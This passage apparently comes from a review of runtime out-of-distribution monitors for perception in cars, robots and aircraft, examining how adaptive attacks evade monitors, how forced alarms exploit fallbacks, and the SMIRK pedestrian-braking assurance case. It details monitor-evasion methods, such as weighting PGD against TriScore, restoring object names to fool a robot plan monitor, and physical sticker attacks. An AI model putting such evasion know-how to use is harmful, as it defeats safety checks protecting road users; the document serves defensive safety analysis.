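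Sehwag and colleagues were the first to study attacks from unfamiliar starting points (cells C and D) in detail. They tested two confidence-based detectors that caught close to 85% of unfamiliar images before an attack but missed up to 99.8% afterward. In a summary of the CIFAR-10 results, the attack succeeded 81.6% of the time against one detector and 47.1% against the other, which relies on training the classifier to be unsure about unfamiliar images. Success also depended on the starting image. One network trained to resist attacks gave the attacker's chosen answer for 22.9% of altered familiar images and 87.9% of images that began as random noise.

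The Mahalanobis score depends only on the distance to the nearest class average, whichever class that is, so a stop sign whose activations end up near the average for speed limit signs gets a low score. To achieve this, the attacker has to control many activations, which is harder than raising one logit. An attack not designed to evade the monitor will often produce activations unlike those of any training image.

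Reconstruction error is averaged over the whole image, so a small area has little effect on it. A patch of 50 by 50 pixels covers less than 1% of a 512 by 512 image, and the average may not rise much even if the autoencoder rebuilds the patch very badly. Faint changes spread over the whole image may also go undetected. Suppose the autoencoder typically gets each value wrong by ten steps, for a mean squared error of 100. If an attacker changes each value by up to four steps and the autoencoder reproduces none of the change, the error rises by at most 16, provided the change is uncorrelated with the existing errors.

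Range monitors miss unusual combinations of activations that are each within range, but an attacker has to satisfy a separate limit for every neuron rather than a single limit on distance. The number of out-of-range neurons changes in whole steps, so it has no useful gradient, but an attacker can instead minimize how far each neuron is out of range.

### Tests that leave the monitor out of the attack

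In *Deciphering the Definition of Adversarial Robustness for Post-Hoc OOD Detectors*, Lorenz, Fernandez and colleagues (2024) tested 16 detectors that work with an already trained classifier. They used three network designs and four datasets: CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, the 1,000-class ImageNet and a 200-class subset of it. They ran four attacks: PGD, a single-step version called FGSM, a version of PGD confined to a patch, and DeepFool, which looks for the smallest alteration that changes the classifier's prediction. All four targeted the classifier without accounting for the detector.

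The table gives AUROCs for five of the detectors on a ResNet-50 network and the full ImageNet set. Guessing would achieve an AUROC of 50%.

| Score | FGSM | DeepFool | PGD | PGD in a patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 70.5% | 60.8% | 4.1% | 22.2% |
| Energy | 74.4% | 63.8% | 0.1% | 10.6% |
| Distance to nearest training images | 68.4% | 58.1% | 55.7% | 48.4% |
| Mahalanobis | 52.9% | 49.2% | 99.95% | 90.0% |
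| Relative Mahalanobis (a later variant) | 73.3% | 65.1% | 95.2% | 51.0% |

The energy score's 0.1% is much worse than guessing. In more than 99.8% of pairs, it rated the attacked image as more familiar than the ordinary one. PGD keeps raising the wrong class's logit long after the prediction has changed, which keeps lowering the energy score. A second threshold for suspiciously low scores would catch these images, but an attacker who knew about it could avoid it by stopping PGD earlier.

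The Mahalanobis score is nearly perfect against PGD and close to guessing against FGSM and DeepFool. Since none of these attacks tried to evade it, the difference comes from side effects of how each attack alters the image. Lorenz and colleagues conclude that all 16 detectors perform inadequately, with partial detection from the two Mahalanobis scores. (The published results for the 200-class subset are identical to those for a different network on the full set, which looks like a copying error. The results in the table above don't depend on either.)

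They also propose a series of increasingly demanding tests, ending with adaptive attacks, but they don't see surviving these attacks as the ultimate goal for OOD detectors. That is reasonable for a detector meant for natural shifts. But if an assurance case claims that a monitor protects against attackers, adaptive attacks are the relevant test.

### What changed when the attack included the monitor

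The TriScore study includes both kinds of test. TriScore combines three scores from the same classifier in the hope that one will catch a crafted image that gets past another. The scores are a version of energy, a measure of how easily the classifier's answer would flip, and a measure of how much its output changes when the image is mirrored or slightly cropped.

In the main test, Gursoy and Mansard ran ten attacks on four ImageNet classifiers and compared TriScore with 15 other detectors. None of the attacks was designed to evade TriScore. TriScore had the best average AUROC on all four classifiers, but these averages were only 62% to 72%. To catch 95% of the attacked images, it would have falsely flagged 71% to 89% of ordinary ones.

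In an appendix experiment, the attacker had full access to TriScore and its settings. The attack took 40 steps within a limit of 4/255 on 2,000 images per classifier, with TriScore's threshold set for a 5% false alarm rate. The table gives the share of images that the classifier got wrong *and* TriScore failed to flag.

| Weight on the monitor | ResNet-50 | RegNet | ViT-B/16 | Swin-T |
|---|---|---|---|---|
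| None ($\lambda=0$) | 77.0% | 44.7% | 33.2% | 16.3% |
| Best for the attacker ($\lambda=0.25$ or $0.5$) | 96.0% | 97.2% | 86.5% | 99.3% |
| Too high ($\lambda=4$) | 24.2% | 14.8% | 20.2% | 21.6% |

Swin-T was the safest of the four classifiers when the attack ignored TriScore, but the least safe when the attack included it. A designer who used the first row to choose a classifier would have picked Swin-T and underestimated the attacker's success rate by a factor of six.

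In the last row, the attack put too much weight on the monitor and did worse on three of the four classifiers than an attack that ignored the monitor. A team that tried only $\lambda=4$ could honestly report that TriScore had survived an adaptive attack. Gursoy and Mansard tried six values of $\lambda$ and concluded that TriScore is not robust to an attacker who targets it.

The images made to evade TriScore also evaded five simpler scores that the attack had not directly targeted, including energy and maximum softmax probability, at least 99% of the time. Keeping the choice of monitor secret may therefore give little protection if the attacker has the classifier and the monitor depends on the classifier's outputs.

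If a monitor misses attacks aimed only at the classifier, that is strong evidence that it is weak, because the attacker wasn't trying to evade it. Detecting these attacks is much weaker evidence of safety, because the monitor may be picking up a side effect that the attacker could easily avoid, such as an excessively large logit. Detection still has some value if real attackers don't know about the monitor, but the safety argument then depends on that assumption, which needs to be justified.

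### A consistency monitor with the same problem

The same drop can happen with monitors that are not OOD detectors. One of the robot models in Trinh and colleagues' study writes a short plan before it moves, and their monitor checks whether that plan agrees with the instruction. It mainly looks for the right object, but also checks the direction of movement, the state of the gripper and whether the text is well formed.

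The simplest attack replaced the object in the plan with a random one from a list of 29. The monitor detected this almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 0.996. When the attack then put the correct object's name back into the corrupted plan, the AUROC fell to 0.493, no better than guessing. When it also corrected the features that the monitor checks for direction and wording, the AUROC was 0.259, meaning the monitor usually rated corrupted plans as more consistent than genuine ones.

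They also ran the attack on the robot in simulation. The simple version and the version with the correct name restored each reduced task success by about 8 percentage points. The monitor flagged 98.9% of the simple attacks but only 5.5% of those with the name restored, which is below its 6.3% false alarm rate on normal runs. Both versions edit text inside the robot's own software, which someone who can only alter the scene could not do directly.

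Attacks on the camera image could get past the monitor without targeting it. The monitor's AUROC never rose above 0.692 against single-step attacks of five strengths. According to Trinh and colleagues, the plan and the movement both come from the same distorted image, so the two signals the monitor relies on can shift together and still agree.

They then added a Mahalanobis score for the robot's movements to form a combined monitor, and set the threshold with normal runs, aiming for an 8% false alarm rate. Under PGD, the robot completed 49.8% of its tasks without a monitor and 42.2% with the combined monitor. The test counts any run with an alarm as a failure, so adding a monitor could not have raised the success rate, and the number of alarms is more informative. The combined monitor raised an alarm in 27.7% of all runs. Based on the published figures, this includes about 20% of all runs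 in which the robot would have failed anyway, so the monitor caught about 40% of the failures. Detection got worse when the attack also tried to keep the movements looking normal.

### How rarely monitors face attacks at all

Most monitors have not had even the easier kind of test. In the survey by Schotschneider and colleagues, ten of the 16 monitors capture unfamiliar inputs, new classes or a shift in conditions. Four capture adversarial inputs, and only one of those four, a monitor for traffic signs, is also among the ten. Even so, the survey's summary chart marks input, activation and output monitors all as addressing adversarial attacks.

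The other three monitors with adversarial entries work differently from the scores above. One compares a classifier's output before and after transforming the image. Another checks whether edges line up between a street scene, its estimated depth and its labelled version. The third estimates how much an image can change before the prediction changes. The survey's list doesn't record whether the attacks took the monitor into account.

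Large comparisons of OOD detectors often leave attacks out as well. In *One Model, Many Behaviors*, Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026) tested 21 detectors on 56 differently trained versions of the same network with eight sets of unfamiliar images, a total of 9,408 combinations. The images included wildlife, textures, handwritten digits, clothing and synthetic pictures that imitate problems such as sensor failure, but none were altered to evade a detector.

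## Deliberately triggered alarms and the fallback behind them

After the monitor's score crosses the threshold, a typical system raises an alarm, waits a few frames to confirm it, switches control to the fallback, runs the fallback, and eventually resumes normal operation. Each step relies on an assumption that is reasonable when the cause is fog or a new camera but that an attacker can violate.

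| Step | Usual assumption | How an attacker can break it |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm | Acceptable inputs rarely score above $t$ | Alter an acceptable input to raise its score |
| Confirmation | False alarms are brief and unrelated | Keep a patch or object in view for longer |
| Switch | The alarm comes while the fallback can still work | Delay the alarm, or trigger it at the worst moment |
| Fallback | The fallback is safe and has its own working sensors | Choose a place where stopping is dangerous, or attack those sensors too |
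| Return | Low scores mean the problem has gone | Lower the score briefly, then resume the attack |

*Physical AI* (2026), a survey of learning-based robots, warns that one shared sensing or timing failure can invalidate both the decision to switch to the fallback and the fallback itself.

### Forcing an alarm

Forcing an alarm is a simpler search problem than adaptive evasion, because the attacker only has to raise one score and the network's prediction doesn't matter. With maximum softmax probability, the attacker can do this by making the network split its probability between two classes. If a range monitor raises an alarm at a count of one, pushing a single neuron out of range is enough. Reconstruction error is harder to raise. In the earlier autoencoder example, a change unrelated to the existing errors raised the score from 100 to at most 116. An attacker who knows those errors can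 push every value further in the same direction, which increases each error from ten steps to 14 and the score to 196.

Fort (2022), in *Adversarial vulnerability of powerful near out-of-distribution detection*, showed that small changes could move images across the threshold in both directions for several scores, including softmax and Mahalanobis. Lyons Keenan, Erfani and Leckie (2025), in *HALO*, measured the two directions separately, using CIFAR-10 for familiar images and CIFAR-100 for unfamiliar ones. The attack could change each pixel value by up to 8/255. The table gives AUROCs for three of the detectors.

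| Detector | No attack | Forced alarms | Evasion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outlier exposure (trained on unaltered unfamiliar images) | 90.6% | 0.4% | 0.2% |
| ATOM (also trained on unfamiliar images altered to evade it) | 91.4% | 3.3% | 49.8% |
| HALO (trained on altered images of both kinds) | 83.4% | 66.9% | 67.5% |

Hardening ATOM against evasion did almost nothing to protect it from forced alarms, so a test report that covers only evasion can miss a serious weakness. Forced alarms aren't always the easier attack, though. In *Perturb-and-Compare Approach for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples in Constrained Access Environments* (2024), a simple detector's AUROC fell from 89.9% to 47.4% under forced alarms and to 13.8% under evasion. All these results come from still images, with no moving vehicle and no fallback.

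### Three alarms in a row

Suppose a camera monitor checks 10 frames a second and wrongly flags 1% of acceptable frames. At 36,000 frames an hour, it raises 360 false alarms, or one every ten seconds. Drivers would not accept a car that braked for each one. A common remedy is to switch to the fallback only after three flagged frames in a row.

If the frames are independent, the chance of three false alarms in a row is $0.01^3$, or one in a million. The car then makes a needless switch about once every 28 hours.

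Video frames aren't independent, however, and false alarms tend to come in runs. If the overall rate is still 1% but each flagged frame has a 90% chance of being followed by another, runs last ten frames on average, and the 360 flagged frames an hour form 36 runs. Each run has a $0.9 \times 0.9$, or 81%, chance of reaching a third frame, so the rule still allows about 29 needless switches an hour, only about a fifth fewer than the 36 without it.

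If an attacker can force an alarm on 90% of frames and the failures occur at random, the attacker will get three consecutive alarms within one second 99.5% of the time. Even an attack that works on only half the frames will produce three in a row in that time about half the time.

The three-frame rule also makes evasion easier. The attacker only has to keep every third frame below the threshold, rather than every frame, so the monitor can flag two thirds of the frames without the car ever switching. The rule also delays every justified switch by 0.2 seconds, in which a car at 108 km/h travels six metres.

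The closest measured evidence comes from emergency braking without an OOD monitor. In *Failure Analysis of Safety Controllers in Autonomous Vehicles Under Object-Based LiDAR Attacks*, Ganiuly, Bolatbek and Smaiyl (2025) simulated a car that detects objects with LiDAR, a sensor that measures distance with laser light. They inserted the expected effects of physical attacks, such as phantom obstacles, into the list of detected objects rather than carrying out the attacks.

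On the highway, phantoms triggered emergency braking in 41.8% of runs. None of these runs ended in a collision, but in 38.7% of them the time gap between vehicles fell below 1.2 seconds immediately afterwards. Requiring an obstacle to appear in three consecutive frames cut false emergency braking by 63.7%. Nearly three quarters of the phantoms that caused braking had lasted less than 0.3 seconds, which at 10 frames a second is three frames at most. An attacker who knew about the rule would make the phantoms last longer.

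The exact percentages may be unreliable, because the results without an attack are not quite consistent. The car was meant to brake when a collision was less than 1.2 seconds away, and it braked in 6.1% of runs, yet the shortest time to collision in any run was 1.6 seconds.

There is little evidence on this part of the problem. No experiment published in 2025 or 2026 appears to have both forced an OOD alarm with an altered image and examined what the vehicle did next.

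### What a needless stop costs

*Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) judges a monitor by how much it improves safety and how much it reduces availability, and counts unnecessary interventions as lost availability. That works if stopping is harmless, but on a motorway or an active runway, a needless stop is also a safety problem.

The monitor in the earlier safety argument prevented about $4.75 \times 10^{-5}$ dangerous outputs per hour. If one needless stop in 1,000 causes a collision, a car that stops needlessly once every 28 hours adds about $3.6 \times 10^{-5}$ collisions per hour. If a collision and a dangerous output are equally bad, that cancels three quarters of the monitor's benefit. At 29 needless stops an hour, the monitor does more harm than good unless fewer than about one stop in 600,000 causes a collision.

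An attacker can make this worse by choosing when to trigger the alarm. The figure of one in 1,000 is an average over ordinary traffic, but an attacker can wait until a lorry is close behind. If an alarm cancels emergency braking, as in SMIRK, the worst time to trigger one is when a pedestrian is in the road.

Repeated needless alarms will also tempt operators to raise the threshold, ignore the alarm or switch the monitor off, each of which makes evasion easier. An attacker could force harmless alarms first and save the dangerous input for later. This sequence is plausible, but there seems to be no measured example of it for perception monitors.

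A needless alarm does less harm when the fallback is gentler. In tests by Ganiuly and colleagues, 27.3% of highway runs ended in a collision when the car ahead vanished from the vehicle's list of detected objects for more than 0.4 seconds. Slowing down whenever detections became unstable cut this to 9.4% and made journeys 6.8% longer.

### A fallback prepared in advance

A badly timed alarm is less dangerous if the vehicle never enters a position from which its fallback would fail. Sinha, Schmerling and Pavone (2023) built a controller on this principle in *Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC*. It uses model predictive control (MPC), which plans a short way ahead, carries out the first action and replans.

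At every step the controller computes two plans. The normal plan uses the vision network's estimate of where the vehicle is. The fallback plan uses only measurements that don't depend on the network, such as speed, and must end in a *recovery set*, a group of states in which the vehicle can stay safe without vision. The fallback plan must reach this set despite any expected disturbance, such as wind, and any vision error within a stated bound. Both plans must begin with the same action, so if an alarm comes at the next step, the vehicle has already started the fallback plan and can continue it.

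In one simulation, a drone whose fallback was to land had to cross a busy road. The controller slowed the drone before the road until it found a crossing that always left a safe landing place on one side. With a comparison controller that planned the landing only after vision failed, the drone came down in the road.

Sinha and colleagues then simulated an aircraft taxiing along a runway. They trained a network on 40,000 images from clear mornings to estimate the aircraft's heading and its distance from the centre line, and tested it in conditions including rain and snow. The monitor used an autoencoder's reconstruction error, and the fallback was to brake to a stop. They counted a vision error of more than 7 degrees or 1.3 metres as a fault.

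They set the threshold with a conformal method on 100 runs and tested it on 900 more. The share of faults the monitor missed stayed within the guaranteed limit at every setting, and needless fallbacks were close to zero even with a limit of 5%. With a limit of 10%, no aircraft left the runway, and over 80% of the stops prevented a failure.

The guarantee for a whole run is

$$\Pr(\text{safe}) \ge 1-\delta-\frac{1}{n+1}-\mathrm{TV},$$

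where $\delta$ is the chosen risk tolerance and $n$ is the number of calibration runs with a fault. TV is the total variation distance, a number from 0 to 1 that measures how much the first faults in operation differ from those in calibration, including their monitor scores. It is zero if the mix of conditions stays the same and the team calibrates with the same controller and a perfect monitor. An attacker who causes large vision errors with low scores can push TV towards 1, and the formula then guarantees nothing.

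The fallback plan has a separate, more robust guarantee. If vision errors stay within the bound until the alarm, the aircraft will stop on the runway regardless of what triggered the alarm or what the camera shows afterwards. A forced alarm therefore can't steer the aircraft off the runway, though it can still make it stop. The guarantee depends on an accurate speed measurement and covers only the dangers included in the model. In the taxiing test, the only such danger was leaving the runway, so stopping in front of a landing aircraft would count as safe.

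### Returning to normal

The taxiing controller does not return to normal after an alarm, so one forced alarm ends the run. *Detecting and Mitigating System-Level Anomalies of Vision-Based Controllers* (Gupta, Chakraborty and Bansal, 2023) uses a temporary fallback for another simulated aircraft. Each flagged image slows the aircraft by 0.01 m/s, and the first unflagged image restores the normal controller. From 5 m/s, a full stop takes 500 flagged images in a row, which is 20 seconds and 50 metres at 25 images a second.

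A brief forced alarm does little harm, but an attacker who wants to evade the monitor needs only one unflagged image to restore normal control. Without an attack, 25.75% of starting states led the aircraft off the runway. The fallback reduced this to 18.24%, so most of the dangerous states remained.

A designer could require 30 consecutive unflagged frames before the system leaves the fallback. But at 10 frames a second, an attacker could keep it there indefinitely by forcing one alarm every three seconds.

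### Predicting danger instead of unfamiliarity

Lin, Dutta and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Monitoring for Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems in Out-of-Distribution Scenarios*, argue that a monitor should predict unsafe outcomes, because many unfamiliar inputs do no harm. In one of their examples, a controller balances a pole on a moving cart. Changing the pole's mass made the motion unlike the training data, but on average the controller still kept the pole up.

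Their monitor uses a vehicle's last five states to predict the next five, and finds the smallest predicted distance to any obstacle. Subtracting the required safety distance gives a safety margin $\hat\rho_t$. The monitor raises an alarm when

$$\hat\rho_t < C_t,$$

where $C_t$ is an allowance for prediction error that grows after the monitor makes mistakes. The monitor also retrains its predictor on cases that it got badly wrong.

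When a small simulated racing car lost five of its 21 LiDAR rays, the monitor caught 94% of safety violations, and 76% of its alarms were justified. In races with up to five other cars, it caught 98% of violations, but about 60% of its alarms were justified.

A strange but harmless pattern on a wall shouldn't trigger this monitor, which removes one easy way to force an alarm. But Lin and colleagues assume error-free knowledge of the vehicle's state, the map and the obstacles. In a real car, much of this information comes from perception, so an attacker could plant a phantom obstacle to force an alarm or hide a real one to prevent it. The reconstruction-error monitor doesn't need the obstacles' positions, but it can't distinguish dangerous novelty from harmless novelty.

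The guarantee on $C_t$ holds for any distribution of inputs, but only on average over a long run, so a 10% error limit still allows many errors close together. In the tests, the measured rates dropped suddenly at difficult places such as sharp corners.

### When one error is unavoidable

Al-Eryani (2026) proves in *Runtime Assurance Under Measurement Attack* that in some cases no monitor can avoid both missed alarms and needless fallbacks. The paper is about mobile phone networks, where a monitor can replace a learned controller with a verified fallback, but the argument is general.

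If an attacker controls one of two sensors measuring the distance to the car ahead, the monitor can't determine which reading is true, however good its software is. When one sensor reads 50 metres and the other 5, the vehicle could brake needlessly if the true distance is 50 metres, or miss a real alarm by carrying on if it is 5. A third sensor that the attacker doesn't control would settle the disagreement by majority.

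If an attacker can control any $q$ measurements and there is no noise, a monitor can avoid both false alarms and missed alarms only if removing any $2q$ measurements still leaves enough to determine whether the system is safe. Otherwise, the attacker can make a safe history and an unsafe one look identical. A monitor with one camera would always have this problem if the attacker could rewrite the whole image. The proof doesn't directly cover attackers who can make only faint changes or add a small patch.

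When the measurements aren't sufficient, Al-Eryani recommends switching to the fallback if *any* state consistent with them is unsafe. This avoids missed alarms, but an attacker who can make the system appear close to danger "owns the switch". The attacker may not need to forge a measurement. A phone's report of a poor connection can be accurate even if its owner caused the problem on purpose, and a camera image can accurately show a cardboard box that someone put in the road. Switching whenever in doubt is sensible if the fallback is safe and causes little disruption, as may be true for a phone mast, but it lets an attacker control a car's brakes on a motorway.

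## Monitors and attacks in automated driving

Most of the fallbacks above slow a vehicle down, but an alarm in SMIRK cancels braking. An attack that evades the monitor can therefore make the car brake unnecessarily.

### What the SMIRK case rests on

The central claim of SMIRK's assurance case is that the pedestrian recognition component meets its safety requirements within the ODD. The ODD covers only a rural single-lane road in clear daylight, with a top speed of 70 km/h, no other traffic, clean sensors and at most one pedestrian.

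The developers identified two hazards. Missing a pedestrian could easily be fatal, but they rated this hazard as highly controllable because the driver can still brake. Needless braking could also be fatal, and they judged that the driver could do nothing about it. The monitor is meant to reduce needless braking.

The developers first gave the monitor's autoencoder the whole camera image. This showed promise for detecting nightfall and heavy fog, but a strange object changed the reconstruction error too little to stand out from the background. The monitor now crops the area around the supposed pedestrian, stretches it to a standard shape and raises an alarm if the mean squared error exceeds 0.004. It is off for objects closer than 10 metres because it could not reliably tell cylinders from people at that range. Once it has rejected an object, it keeps rejecting it regardless of later images.

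A separate team then tested the component on simulated images that had played no part in its development. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* gives these results:

| Measure | Limit | Network alone | Network with monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| False detections per 100 images, within 80 m | 0.1 | 0.21 | 0.015 |
| Pedestrians missed within 50 m | 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| Five-image sequences with two or more misses, within 80 m | 1% or 3% | 0.13% | 2.3% |

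The network fails the first requirement without the monitor, so the safety claim depends on the monitor. But the monitor rejected 2,762 correct pedestrian detections while removing 307 false ones within 80 metres. This ratio might be better on a real road, because about 97% of the test images contained a pedestrian. The last row has two limits because the written requirement allows 1% of sequences and the results tables allow 3%. With the monitor running, SMIRK meets the 3% limit but not the 1% limit.

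Of those 2,762 wrongly rejected detections, 2,546 were of the same simulated person, a male construction worker. The monitor rejected 3.8% of the correct detections of him, compared with 0.02% for a woman in business clothes. The likely reason is his work clothes, which were not designed to force an alarm but differed from the casual and business clothes in the training images. All the wrong rejections happened within 50 metres, so they matter most at lower speeds or when someone steps out late.

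The evidence that the monitor catches unfamiliar objects is weaker. The developers wanted to prevent braking for things like animals and traffic cones, but they tested with plain spheres, cubes, cones and pyramids. The monitor rejected every shape that the network mistook for a pedestrian, but the images came from only 80 simulated scenarios, and neighbouring images in a scenario are nearly identical. If each scenario counts as one independent trial, zero misses in 80 trials shows with 95% confidence only that the miss rate for these shapes is below about 3.7%.

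An attacker may need to fool the monitor just once. In all 25 simulated tests with pedestrians, SMIRK started braking on the first image after the predicted time to collision fell below four seconds. If a pattern on someone's coat triggers the monitor's alarm on that image, the car will not brake for that person then or later. The driver gets no warning, because SMIRK has no user interface.

Evading the monitor may not require an attack algorithm. The network would classify a life-size photograph of a person in a business suit as a pedestrian, and the autoencoder would probably not flag it as unfamiliar. The attacker would still have to mount the photograph on something that the radar detects.

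The developers left deliberate attacks out of scope, so none of this contradicts their claims. They recommend that car makers consider safety and cybersecurity together, and they planned to use SMIRK for later studies of attacks.

### Which standard covers an altered road sign

Carmakers divide this work among several standards. ISO 26262 covers hazards caused by faults, such as a broken component or a software bug. ISO 21448, the SOTIF standard that SMIRK's developers followed, covers hazards that arise when nothing is broken but the system isn't good enough for the situation. *Performance Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection on Trained Neural Networks* (Henriksson, Berger and colleagues, 2022) gives misclassification by an object detector as an example of such a hazard.

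Under ISO 21448, engineers classify situations as known or unknown and as safe or unsafe, then try to shrink both unsafe groups. Henriksson and colleagues argue that driving somewhere too different from the training data is a major hazard, and that the process should therefore lead to a requirement for a monitor. This gives the monitor a place in the safety argument, but the standard excludes deliberate attacks, although it does cover "reasonably foreseeable misuse", such as a driver relying too heavily on the system.

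Two more documents cover other parts of the problem. ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, adapts the safety work to AI components, including their training data and testing. ISO/SAE 21434, published in 2021, covers cybersecurity. The table shows how all four documents would apply at a stop sign.

| What goes wrong | Main standard |
|---|---|
| A memory fault corrupts the camera image | ISO 26262 |
| Snow covers half the sign and the network misreads it | ISO 21448 |
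| The training data contained too few signs of this design | ISO/PAS 8800, alongside ISO 21448 |
| Someone puts stickers on the sign to make the network misread it | ISO/SAE 21434 |

The second and fourth rows may involve the same weakness in the network. If a teenager puts a band's sticker on the sign and the network happens to misread it, the failure falls under ISO 21448, but it becomes a cybersecurity matter if someone chose the sticker to cause the misreading, even if the camera image is identical.

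Safety and security work also produce different results. Safety engineers estimate how often a car will meet a situation and how often it will handle it. Under ISO/SAE 21434, security engineers grade an attack's feasibility by factors such as the time, expertise and equipment it needs. A safety team can therefore report a 5% miss rate for a monitor, and a security team can rate an altered sign as a low-feasibility attack, without anyone measuring how often the monitor would miss that sign. Security engineers can also easily leave the sign out of their analysis, because the attacker never touches the car.

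### Performance without an attacker

*Benchmarking Vision Foundation Models for Input Monitoring in Autonomous Driving* (Keser, Orhan and colleagues, 2025) provides the best recent baseline. Its monitors use vision foundation models, which are large networks trained on varied images for many purposes. One of these models turns each street photograph into a list of features, and a second model learns which features are normal in the Cityscapes training images.

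The strongest version used a normalizing flow for the second step. A flow learns a reversible transformation $g$ that turns the features of ordinary images into values that follow a standard bell curve. If $h(x)$ is the list of features for image $x$, the monitor score is

$$s(x) = -\log \mathcal{N}\big(g(h(x));\,0,I\big) - \log\big|\det J_g(h(x))\big|.$$

The first term is large when the transformed features lie far from the centre of the bell curve. The second term corrects for how much $g$ stretches or squeezes the space around the image, where $J_g$ is the matrix of derivatives of $g$. The result is a proper probability density, so an image with rare features gets a high score.

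This table gives miss rates at a 5% false alarm rate. The flow uses features from Grounding DINO, a foundation model built to find objects from written descriptions. The other two scores, the energy score and GradNorm, come from a network trained to label street scenes. GradNorm uses the network's gradients.

| Unfamiliar images | Energy | GradNorm | Grounding DINO with a flow |
|---|---|---|---|
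| Real obstacles on the road | 97% | 43% | 16% |
| Artificial objects added to street photographs | 97% | 94% | 2% |
| Dense artificial fog | 99% | 6% | 0% |
| Artificial rain on the lens | 99% | 0% | 2% |

The energy score did no better than guessing, which would miss 95%. The flow did far better, but its miss rate varied widely with conditions. On real photographs it missed 2% of night scenes, 4% of snow scenes and 35% of rain scenes. It also missed 36% of images with light artificial fog. Using a single miss rate for "bad weather" in an assurance case would hide most of this variation.

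A monitor's results can also change when only the perception network changes. Henriksson and colleagues tested ODIN, which slightly alters each image and then computes a softmax-based score, on four classifiers trained on CIFAR-10 with the same settings. On images of random noise, ODIN's AUROC was 99.8% with one classifier and 5.5% with another. With the second classifier, noise nearly always scored as more familiar than real photographs.

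Keser and colleagues also tested whether their monitor could identify images that a perception network handles badly. They ran a network trained on Cityscapes on street scenes from India and kept only the quarter of images that the monitor scored as most familiar. The overlap between the network's labels and the correct ones, by a standard measure, rose from 43.6% to 49.4%. This is a real improvement, but a monitor that rejects three quarters of the images would be of little use in a car.

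These results cover natural and simulated shifts and provide little evidence about attacks. Grounding DINO's weights and the Cityscapes images are publicly available, so an attacker could build a close copy of the monitor and test attacks on it. Even if the car maker kept its flow and threshold secret, the attacker would already have most of the monitor.

### Detecting attacks on traffic sign classifiers

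*Adversarial Attack Detection using Normalizing Flows* (Gasimov, 2026), a bachelor's thesis from the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, tested a related monitor against attacks, using six traffic sign classifiers and four collections of signs. One version of the monitor used a normalizing flow trained directly on the pixels of ordinary sign images. In another, the flow also received activations from the classifier's first layer.

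The attacks were FGSM, PGD and APGD, a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size. All three targeted the sign classifier but not the monitor, so the results belong in cell A. The table covers one classifier, ResNet18, under APGD. The last four columns are AUROCs for detecting the attack.

| Signs | Classifier accuracy, before and after attack | Maximum softmax | Mahalanobis | Flow on pixels | Flow on pixels and activations |
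|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US | 99.9% → 0.7% | 81.6% | 98.2% | 98.3% | 99.7% |
| German | 99.2% → 3.4% | 49.8% | 95.2% | 98.9% | 98.6% |
| Slovenian | 96.1% → 0.2% | 42.0% | 88.0% | 80.1% | 97.9% |
| Synthetic | 98.3% → 0.01% | 32.4% | 99.0% | 98.7% | 98.1% |

In Gasimov's thesis, the flow with activations had a higher AUROC than the pixel-only flow in 39 of 72 comparisons across all the classifiers, sign collections and attacks. It scored higher in most comparisons on the US and Slovenian signs and in none on the German ones. These results don't support Gasimov's conclusion that the pixel-only flow is clearly the better design, though it does need much less computation.

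The thesis's more useful finding is that detection got worse when the flow used activations from later in the classifier. According to Gasimov, a successful attack makes a stop sign's late activations resemble those of an ordinary speed limit sign, so the flow rates them as familiar. If so, an attack designed only to fool the classifier also partly evades a monitor of its late layers, as it does a monitor based on softmax.

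The monitor would probably do worse against an adaptive attacker, for two reasons. First, the attacks could change each pixel value by up to a tenth of its full range, or about 25 of 255 steps, which is over six times the limit in the TriScore tests. Such a large change gives a pixel-based monitor a lot to detect. Second, the attacks left ResNet18 with almost no correct answers, so an attacker could probably weaken them to lower the monitor's score and still fool the classifier. An adaptive attack of this kind defeated TriScore. Gasimov lists adaptive attackers among the monitor's limitations.

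Another way to detect attacks is to test whether a small change to the image changes the classifier's output. VisionGuard, which Kantaros, Carpenter and colleagues proposed in 2020, compresses the image slightly, classifies it again and raises an alarm if the output changes too much. They claim it works regardless of the attack method and report that it detected attacks better than earlier defences on handwritten digits and two sets of general photographs.

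That claim is doubtful if the attacker knows how the monitor works, because the attacker can include the compression step in the search for a change that gives the same wrong answer before and after compression. VisionGuard relies on a fragility that many digital attacks have, but a printed attack might get past it even without such a search, because it already has to survive blur, distance and changing light.

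### How realistic attacks are on the road

A common objection to all these tests is that nobody can alter individual pixels in a moving car's camera image. The objection is largely right for faint pixel changes, and an attacker who could reach the data between the camera and the network might have simpler ways to cause a crash.

Fine patterns on a real object are useless at a distance because the camera can't resolve them. SMIRK's simulated camera has 752 pixels across a 45-degree view. In its images, a stop sign 75 cm wide spans about 14 pixels at 50 metres and 68 at 10 metres, so a detail 1 cm wide spans less than a fifth of a pixel at 50 metres. A higher-resolution camera would show more detail, but the sign would still grow in the image as the car approached.

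Early physical tests supported the objection. In *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection in Autonomous Vehicles*, Lu, Sibai and colleagues (2017) photographed altered stop signs from different distances and angles. The network read most of the pictures correctly, and the researchers suggested that a car would misread such a sign only within a small range of distances.

In *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2018) designed stickers to work despite changes in distance and angle. Black and white stickers on a real stop sign made a classifier give the wrong label the researchers had chosen in every laboratory image and in 84.8% of the video frames from a moving car. The stickers were easy to see but could pass for graffiti. This result disproves the general claim that changes in distance and angle prevent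 physical attacks, though the study involved one classifier and a small number of signs.

Tracking software makes attacks harder because it keeps a record of an object even when the network misses it in one frame. *Fooling Detection Alone is Not Enough* (Jia, Lu et al., 2020) found that an attack aimed only at detection had to succeed in over 98% of frames to affect tracking. An attack that also targeted the tracker, by making an object appear to move in the wrong direction, needed only three frames on average to reach a success rate of nearly 100%. As with monitors, the extra component gave a lot of protection until the attack took it into account.

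A second type of sensor, such as lidar, should also help, since stickers on a sign don't change its shape. But an attacker who can choose an object's shape may be able to fool both sensors. In *Invisible for both Camera and LiDAR*, Cao, Wang and colleagues (2021) designed objects to evade perception software that combines camera and lidar data, and succeeded more than 90% of the time. They also 3D-printed such an object and recorded it with real sensors. The collisions they report happened in simulation, where the car hit the object every time.

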